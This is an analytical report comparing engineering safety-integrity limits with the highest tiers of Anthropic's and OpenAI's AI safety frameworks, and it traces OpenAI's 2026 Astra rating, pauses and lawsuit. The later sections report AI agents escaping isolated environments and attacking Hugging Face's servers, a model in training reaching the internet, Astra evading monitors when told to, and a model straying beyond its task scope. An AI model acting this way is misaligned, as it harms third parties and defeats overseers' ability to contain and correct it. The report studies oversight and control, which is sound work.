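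For physical faults, engineers can support the figure with calculations from component failure data and redundancy, but the requirement that Littlewood and Strigini cite excluded software faults. DO-178A, the industry's 1985 software guidance, set no numerical limit for software errors because its writers had found no method of estimating them that they could trust to the level required. They asked for good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that a very low failure probability was still required and that, because nobody could prove it, the industry was certifying software by a method that fell far short of the assurance needed.

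Some readers drew the opposite conclusion from Littlewood and Strigini's work, arguing that if nobody can demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, regulators were right to certify software without asking for a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that a calculation is useful even when it shows limited grounds for confidence, because regulators and the public ought to know how limited those grounds are. This seems right, but it doesn't settle what a regulator should do with an aircraft that is ready to fly.

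Service records add evidence later, but those from one type of aircraft are unlikely to confirm the required failure rate even by the time the fleet retires. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft finished its 100 million hours without a single failure of the system, the test-time formula would support a failure rate no lower than about 4.6 per 100 million hours at 99% confidence, which is 46 times the required rate. A good record can also end suddenly. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

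Ladkin describes an accident that shows how a calculation can miss a cause altogether, even without software. In May 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed over Thailand after a thrust reverser, which directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway, deployed in flight. A hydromechanical interlock was supposed to prevent this, and Ladkin gives its certification requirement as less than one failure in a billion hours. At the time, nobody knew of any way the interlock could fail, so no calculation based on known kinds of failure could have included the one that later tests found. The tests showed that the interlock's rubber seals became brittle with age and could shed hard particles, which could stop a valve from closing fully.

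Aviation is therefore consistent with the limit, if the limit is on what designers can justify in advance. Engineers can set a target of one failure in a billion hours, design hardware for it and perhaps meet it in software too, but they can't confirm before the first flight that new software has met it.

A better objection to the ceiling, from Ladkin, is that people sometimes have good reason to ask for a stricter target. He estimates that some electronic components in cars may run for a total of about 10 billion hours over the lives of all the vehicles that contain them. At one dangerous failure per billion hours, there would be about ten such failures, and IEC 61508 provides no way to specify a lower rate for a single system.

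### The limit for nuclear software

Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either lower the reliability required of software to a level they can test or give up measuring whether the software meets the requirement. Aviation gave up the measurement, while the British nuclear industry lowered the requirement. Littlewood and Strigini cite 1991 draft guidance from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, under which a safety analysis could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

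This is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, so the British figure was ten times more cautious than the IEC limit. Testers can also demonstrate it with 99% confidence by running about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure, which takes about a month at one demand a minute.

A reactor may need much more protection than this. Littlewood and Strigini say that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. If the designers could claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for its software, they would need a further factor of 1,000 from protection that does not depend on it. The software and the other protection would also have to fail almost independently. If the causes of just 5% of the software's failures also disabled the other protection, both would fail on 5 demands in a million, which is fifty times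 the limit.

By 2011, designers of the proposed UK EPR, a newer reactor, faced a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion demands. With the same limit on software, the rest of the protection would have to supply a factor of 100,000, the most IEC allows for a whole electronic system at SIL 4. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that such requirements were getting stricter without matching progress in ways to check them. They say that when the evidence falls short, people can deploy the system with limited confidence, decide not to deploy it, or accept a less strict requirement, at least for the system's early years in service. They would treat the last choice as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and would not stretch the technical evidence to avoid it.

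## What do frontier AI frameworks say about their highest tiers?

A developer that writes a frontier framework has to plan for models it has not built yet. Companies have usually described the next tier in some detail and left parts of the higher ones blank. Anthropic has called its own later levels "largely undefined", a phrase that could refer to four different omissions. The developer may not have said

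- what a model must be able to do to enter the tier,
- which safeguards the tier requires,
- whether there is a tier for which safeguards would not be enough, or
- what happens if a model enters the tier before its safeguards are ready.

A policy can specify one of these and leave the others open. OpenAI, for example, has written detailed thresholds for its highest tier but has not said which safeguards that tier requires.

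### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2025

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable, and to define each AI safety level (ASL) before reaching it. In a post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explains that it had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but deliberately left ASL-4 and above for later, because it was harder to choose the right safeguards for models several generations away.

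Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had two capability thresholds. A model would reach one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It would reach the other if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up the growth in effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms).

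Both thresholds led to ASL-3 safeguards, and the research threshold was likely to require stronger security. Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require ASL-4. Yet whenever a model moved up to ASL-3, Anthropic had to run a further assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, even though there was no ASL-4 threshold to compare it with.

According to the list of revisions in Anthropic (2026), version 2.1 of the company's framework, released in March 2025, added a threshold called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. It also split the AI research threshold in two, so that replacing an entry-level researcher and dramatically speeding up AI progress (AI R&D-5) counted as different levels of danger.

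Two months later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still lacked most of the safeguards for both. For CBRN-4, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 protection against misuse and theft, and planned to describe that protection in a future update. For AI R&D-5, it required at least ASL-4 security but expected that this might not be enough, and it described that security only by its aim of preventing states from stealing the model's weights.

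Version 2.2 required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. Developers learn what a model can do mainly by testing it once training is under way, so following this rule would have required good forecasts. To allow for some uncertainty in deciding when to move from ASL-2 to ASL-3, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it.

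Anthropic put cyberattacks on a list of capabilities to investigate and left the threshold and safeguards for them to a later version. It reasoned that by the time models had cyberattack abilities, the evidence might show that stricter safeguards were unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities.

A level that a company has defined can also change shortly before it applies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, and its one substantive change was to a footnote on ASL-3 security. Until then, the only insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

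### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic says the earlier policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that ASL-3 proved feasible at a reasonable cost. But it gives three reasons why the same approach might not work at higher levels.

Anthropic found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. It had hoped that a model crossing one would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models began passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, and the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the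 time they finish.

The research threshold was also hard to apply. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. But it acknowledged that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Since it could not rely on the threshold alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

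Politics was another reason. Anthropic had expected governments to help with the hardest safeguards once the dangers were clear, but governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness and growth.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that one company might be unable to implement the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on the security of model weights. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. The report calls this level "currently not possible" and says reaching it will probably require help from the national security community.

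RAND's statement resembles the IEC's note that the SIL 4 limit represents what engineers can currently achieve. The closest similarity is that experts in both cases describe a degree of protection that a designer may need but can't claim to have at present. But SL5 covers only theft and intrusion, so RAND's statement doesn't show that safeguards against misuse by customers are impossible. It also doesn't rule out a government and a company reaching SL5 together.

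Anthropic says it considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to comply with, but rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. This explanation seems candid, but the stricter levels would have constrained Anthropic itself, and rewriting the policy spared it from having to meet a demanding version of ASL-4 on its own.

### What replaced the levels

Anthropic now publishes two sets of measures. The first lists what it plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second matches capabilities with the safeguards that Anthropic thinks would adequately control the risk if the whole industry adopted them. The higher levels therefore now include some safeguards, but only as recommendations.

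Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and will grade its own progress. One early goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on unconventional ways to greatly improve information security. Another was to develop a way to attack its own systems that would uncover more weaknesses than hundreds of outside participants had found together.

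Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose and how well its safeguards reduce them. The reports must cover any gap between its current measures and those it recommends for the industry. Anthropic can therefore end up disclosing that its protection falls short of what it considers adequate, a shortfall the old policy was designed to prevent. External experts review the reports in certain circumstances.

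Anthropic's old pledge not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is no longer a general rule. In version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect on 2 April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it, and said this was also true under version 3.0. This gives outsiders little to hold the company to, because any developer is free to pause without a policy.

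Version 3.1 also corrected a threshold in Version 3.0, which had referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic meant that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast, but the wording could also mean that researchers had become twice as productive. The two can differ a great deal, since researchers who get twice as much done might still have to wait for the same computers.

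Two more revisions followed in the next eight weeks. In version 3.2, Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, the company revised its threshold for new chemical or biological weapons to more closely match the danger it had in mind.

### OpenAI's Critical thresholds

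OpenAI took almost the opposite approach, describing in detail what would put a model in its highest tier but leaving the safeguards for that tier unspecified. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A High capability makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, while a Critical capability, the highest tier, could open a new route with no ready precedent.

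A model reaches Critical if it meets one of the following descriptions.

- In biology, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It also qualifies if, when connected to suitable equipment, it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human help.
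- In cybersecurity, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal, also counts.
- In self-improvement, it is a superhuman research agent, or it makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks.

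In all three areas, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share.

It is less clear when development may start again. Read literally, the framework ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if nobody has built them. But elsewhere it requires any system with Critical capabilities to have safeguards during development that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It sets no numerical limit for the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership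 then decides, with oversight from a board committee.

Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The rationale is that once a dangerous capability is widely available, one company's restrictions prevent less harm. In the pressure vessel analogy, a plant could fit a weaker valve because the factory next door had none, although the factory's vessel does not make the plant's own any less dangerous. The clause makes more sense for misuse, where an attacker refused by one model can turn to another, than for accidents during a company's own training.

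OpenAI's framework has no tier for which it rules out adequate safeguards. In its summary of changes, OpenAI writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Its halt would become permanent if it never specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI wrote the framework expecting to specify them. The Critical tier also has no upper boundary, so it includes both models that barely qualify and models that are far more dangerous. Similarly, the letter "b" in IEC's risk graph covers any need for risk reduction beyond what a single electronic system can provide.

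### A second OpenAI framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework applies to smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It grades most risks in three tiers. Its descriptions of Tier 3 for cyberattacks and biology match those of Critical almost word for word.

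The document also covers loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model reaches Tier 3 in this category if it outperforms the best human experts in most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control. This is the closest OpenAI comes to describing a tier at which safeguards are insufficient, but the description includes the failure of only one safeguard, monitoring. OpenAI also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those related to self-improvement.

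OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to interfere in an election. It says its approach is at an early stage and that watching for such campaigns after release may work better than testing models beforehand. The first version of its Preparedness Framework included a persuasion threshold at Critical, the highest tier, but OpenAI removed it in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm.

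If a model's residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures have reduced that risk sufficiently. This rule applies even where nobody has defined a tier, but it depends on what OpenAI considers acceptable. It restricts deployment, whereas the halt in the Preparedness Framework applies to development.

### The revision announced in 2026

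In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed a broader approach than the current framework and would revise it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated from 2023.

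The revision apparently did not arrive in time. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model under the existing framework. Later that month, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. It treated full safety cases, as used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

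By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of its new processes, along with stronger isolation and monitoring, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It appears not to have published version 3 of its Preparedness Framework by then, so its practices had changed before the text that was supposed to govern them.

### Other developers and the European Code

Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months of the original, according to Anthropic. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 differed by including a tier at which safeguards were insufficient by definition. This was its highest tier, also called critical, and it applied to a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe and whose risk Meta could not mitigate in the planned deployment. Meta would stop developing such a model, but it decided for itself when a model belonged in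 that tier.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it define measurable tiers for each major risk and must include at least one that the model has not reached. If a company finds the risk unacceptable under criteria it sets itself, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, by adding safeguards or by restricting, withholding or withdrawing the model.

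The rule requiring an unreached tier keeps the scale open at the top, whereas the SIL scale ends at SIL 4. OpenAI's Tier 3 for cyberattacks matches its Critical threshold, so if a model reached Critical, OpenAI would have no higher tier for that risk and would seem to need a new one.

### What each policy leaves open

| Policy | Threshold for the highest tiers | Safeguards for them | Tier at which safeguards are not enough | Rule until safeguards are ready |
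|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | None for ASL-4 | Not defined | None | Confirm that ASL-4 is not needed |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Yes for weapons and AI research, none for cyberattacks | Mostly undefined | None | Describe safeguards before training or deploying a model that needs them |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 and later (2026) | Yes, with two later revisions | Recommended for the whole industry | None announced | Publish goals and remaining risks; no general duty to pause |
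| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Yes, in three areas | Not defined | None | Halt development until safeguards are specified |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Yes, but exploratory for most loss of control and absent for manipulation | General measures | None, though one tier assumes that monitoring can fail | Do not deploy if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The column on insufficient safeguards, which corresponds to the SIL 4 ceiling, is nearly empty. OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits on capability in December 2026, as reported in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, but this proposal is not a tier in the company's own policy.

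### Whether to define a tier early

In 2025, Anthropic made the main case for leaving higher tiers open. It argued that the technology changes too quickly for anyone to anticipate the right safeguards for models far beyond the current ones. A company that sets safeguards too early might put effort into the wrong protection or hold back a useful model unnecessarily.

Anthropic's own experience gives this some support, because its first policy set a detailed requirement that it later found it did not know how to meet. The policy required a safety margin in its tests, to allow for models scaled up sixfold. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

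Critics reply that a company can't be held to a promise it hasn't written yet. Zach Stein-Perlman made this point about OpenAI in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on his site AI Lab Watch. He thought the 2025 version was clearly better than the previous one, especially because it covered the risk of misaligned models used inside the company. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities and generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

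In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in particular to the removal of persuasion. He accepted that society has to deal with some of this risk, but argued that a preparedness framework exists so that developers track and evaluate dangers long before they become problems. If a company waits until it understands a risk well enough to define a tier, it may have little time to prepare safeguards.

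The criticism seems too strong for OpenAI's halt. A company can stop development without knowing which safeguards it will eventually need, so OpenAI can follow the instruction as soon as a model reaches Critical. The criticism is more convincing about the conditions for resuming development. If OpenAI writes the standard for resuming only after it has a Critical model, it will do so when every week of delay hurts the company, and it will also judge whether it has met that standard.

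Anthropic's argument is a better reason for leaving out the details of a safeguard than for leaving out the result the safeguard has to achieve. IEC did not know in 1998 which valves and controllers engineers would use decades later, but it could still say how rarely they were allowed to fail. A developer could also state how much risk it would accept from a model at its highest tier and let its engineers work out how to meet that limit. The figure might be wrong or hard to verify, as IEC's critics say of the SIL bands, but the developer would have chosen it before it had a finished model waiting for release.

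## What happened when a model reached OpenAI's Critical tier?

In August 2026, OpenAI found that Astra, a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, might be Critical, but it had not yet specified the safeguards for a Critical model. The dangerous capability was in cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted work on the model, wrote new requirements and began releasing it within four weeks of the first warning. Later in September, OpenAI had to stop training its most capable models after a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed.

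### The pauses in August

OpenAI was already tightening its security when the first results came in. In July, its AI agents had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra took no part in the attack, and OpenAI had not rated any other model Critical.

OpenAI first gave notice on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It wrote that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* pointed out that this was a preliminary assessment and not yet a classification.

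Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow down development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this. However, the framework uses the word "halt" for a Critical model.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and tests. Some work on Astra already met the new requirements and continued, but a significant number of its workloads remained paused.

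Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns, and noted that the company had committed in its framework to pausing at Critical. The dates suggest the framework did not cause the two-week pause. OpenAI described that pause in the past tense on 18 August, so it had probably begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but it later wrote that it had paused the training after the attack to make its systems more secure. The restrictions that began on 7 August are easier to attribute to the Critical tier.

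The new requirements included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also rebuilt its network controls so that a single breach would not give a model internet access. On 28 August, with the requirements in place, it restarted the large run, which was for future versions of Astra, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

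### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. That score was hard to interpret because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

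In assessments led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also turned an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

These results are alarming, but they don't show everything the threshold describes. Under one of its two descriptions, a Critical model can attack *many* well-protected critical systems without human help, whereas OpenAI's published examples were a browser, an operating system and a set of flaws in one browser component. The framework lets the company judge from all its evidence, some of which it may not have published. OpenAI seems to have been cautious, which was reasonable because testing Astra against many more critical systems would have taken time and carried risks.

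### The safeguards for release

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack someone, or the model could take harmful actions nobody asked for.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, used automated classifiers to catch requests that got past the refusals, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. It initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. To guard against unrequested actions, it trained the model to stay within its authorised scope and added monitors that read its reasoning and can stop it. OpenAI concluded that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and began the release on 3 September.

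Oddly, OpenAI announced on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient for release while reporting that it was still carrying out a new wave of attacks on them. It had finished new rounds of these tests by the time of the release two days later, and could presumably have reversed the conclusion it had announced.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security restrictions in other tests, and that the company treats monitoring as a second layer of protection behind alignment. But that second layer matters most when alignment has failed, and a misaligned model might try to avoid detection without being told to.

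### Whether OpenAI published a Critical standard

OpenAI described what it had done for Astra in some detail, but it does not appear to have published a general standard for Critical models. Its announcement of the rating linked to the April 2025 update of the Preparedness Framework, which has an appendix on the High standard for security and misuse but no equivalent for Critical.

The closest thing to a general standard is a short passage in the 1 September announcement about models with Astra's level of cyber capability. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" malicious use and quickly detect and contain dangerous actions by the model itself. The 2025 framework had already stated that safeguards for Critical models would need to deal with both malicious people and misaligned models. The new passage added little that an engineer could use to decide whether a different model passed,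 because it did not specify how often a safeguard could fail or how quickly the monitors had to act.

The requirements of 18 August were more specific about development. OpenAI had to use monitoring whenever it trained or evaluated models with tools, if the models were at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitors reported a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they had to pause the activity. An outsider could use a rule like this to check OpenAI's conduct if the company released the records. But the rule only covers how the company responds to an alert and doesn't specify how much risk may remain with all the safeguards in place.

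Both sets of requirements were also responses to cyber risk. If OpenAI trained a model that reached Critical in biology, it could not infer which safeguards that model needed from the filters and monitors designed for Astra's cyberattacks.

### Two readings of the halt

On a sympathetic reading, OpenAI met its own condition. The framework required it to stop until it had specified adequate safeguards. By 1 September it had specified, built and tested them, although the halt clause required only that it specify them. OpenAI has described the framework as a guide for planning what to do as dangerous capabilities emerge, and it took a similar approach in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. The new requirements also caused delays, so they were more than a change of wording.

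A bolder version of this reading, in which the halt clause had lapsed because OpenAI had outgrown the framework, is hard to reconcile with the company's continued reliance on the framework. On 18 August OpenAI said that it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. But OpenAI also said it would build on the framework, and two weeks later it used the same framework to rate Astra and approve its release.

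Critics could argue that a halt clause should constrain a company before it has a model it wants to release. OpenAI had planned to update the framework first. Instead, it specified Astra's safeguards in the 25 days between the first warning and the confirmed rating, when it already knew what Astra could do and which safeguards it could build. It then decided for itself that they were sufficient. Nobody outside the company could have said on 6 August what standard Astra would have to meet. Stein-Perlman had warned of something close to this in 2025.

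The dispute is harder to settle because OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it confirmed Astra's Critical rating. If the halt requirement applied only to a confirmed Critical model, it may never have taken effect, because Astra had no Critical rating until the safeguards were ready. If it applied as soon as OpenAI could not rule out Critical, the company should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, but it did not. The framework requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, but the halt requirement refers to reaching the threshold.

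OpenAI has a decent case based on the clause's wording alone, but the critics' reading of its purpose is more convincing. A company can always satisfy a rule of this kind if it can delay the rating until it has written the standard. It can do so in good faith, just by taking time to be sure of the evidence.

### The containment failure in September

On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no access to the live internet reached a public chatbot during a training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitors would detect any successful attempt.

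The monitors detected the breach. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's August rule allowed 30 minutes for an alert about a critical security boundary. If this alert was in that category, the company missed the limit by about two hours. A rule written in advance does little good if the staff on duty are unsure whether it applies, or if the stop mechanism does not work.

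OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own systems again to look for other gaps. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to different incidents, in which agents had probed government websites, and counted it as the second pause in three months.

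Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to a Russian news report, The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. That was 11 days after the breach. The wider pause was somewhat shorter because it began after the affected run was stopped.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the model had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, describing it as its most aligned model to date, partly because it was better at staying in scope.

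In November, OpenAI said it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. OpenAI wanted to sell Astra, and no published threshold forced it to wait. This is some evidence against the most cynical view of the events of August, that OpenAI would always write standards its models could pass.

But GPT-6 Astra had the same Critical rating and OpenAI released it, so the rating does not explain this decision. The models differed in how they behaved, which a capability tier does not measure.

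### What prompted each stop

OpenAI stopped or delayed work at least five times between July and September, for different reasons.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack, by OpenAI's later account | More secure training systems and wider monitoring |
| Work on Astra below the new security requirements, from 7 August | A possible Critical rating | Each workload had to meet the requirements |
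| Its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The attack and the warning about Astra | New safety and security requirements |
| Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models, until 1 October | The containment failure | A confirmed fix and further security tests |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay within the scope of tasks | OpenAI had to meet its safety standards |

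OpenAI showed that a company can stop without a detailed rule written beforehand, and it made a considerable sacrifice to do so. The September pause even had clearer conditions for resuming than the Critical tier did, because the company knew what had gone wrong and could name the gap it had to close. With Astra, it had to guard against attacks that had not happened yet, so it was much harder to say when the safeguards were good enough.

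Most of these stops, however, came after a model had already misbehaved. The models that attacked Hugging Face were below Critical, so the halt clause would not have stopped their development even if OpenAI had followed it exactly. Capability tiers are supposed to prompt action before such an incident, but only the second stop in the table was a direct response to a tier.

Without a published standard, outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI resumed too early. Eleven days might have been plenty of time to deal with one network fault, or far too little to find the others. Engineers who keep a SIL 4 function after IEC's review at least know in advance the limit on its risk reduction.

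### New controls and outside assessors

OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room on 9 November to deal with the failure to stop the September run. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job must get the system's permission before a model produces output. Once someone orders a stop, the job can get output for at most 35 more seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

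The kill switch should prevent a repeat of the long delay in September, but it works only after a person or a monitor decides to stop the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system. OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses a model as an agent. The September run already had a safety case, so the value of this requirement depends on how well people test its assumptions.

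In the same month, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Outside assessors could answer part of the criticism about Astra, because OpenAI would no longer be the only one judging its safeguards, but the assessors would still need a standard for judging the safeguards.

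### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in safeguards.

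Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* clarifies that these were cases in which OpenAI had reported losing control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number shows that the problem went beyond one bad test, but it partly reflects how openly OpenAI reported to the attorney general, so it can't be used to compare the company with less forthcoming rivals.

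In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also pointed to the technical reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

The state relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and no court has ruled on the claims. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which would total only $200,000 per defendant if each of the 80 incidents counted once. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter much more. If the state wins an order to change OpenAI's practices, a judge could set conditions on training and testing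 that, unlike the Preparedness Framework, the company could not revise by itself.

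## How much risk reduction can be shown for AI safeguards?

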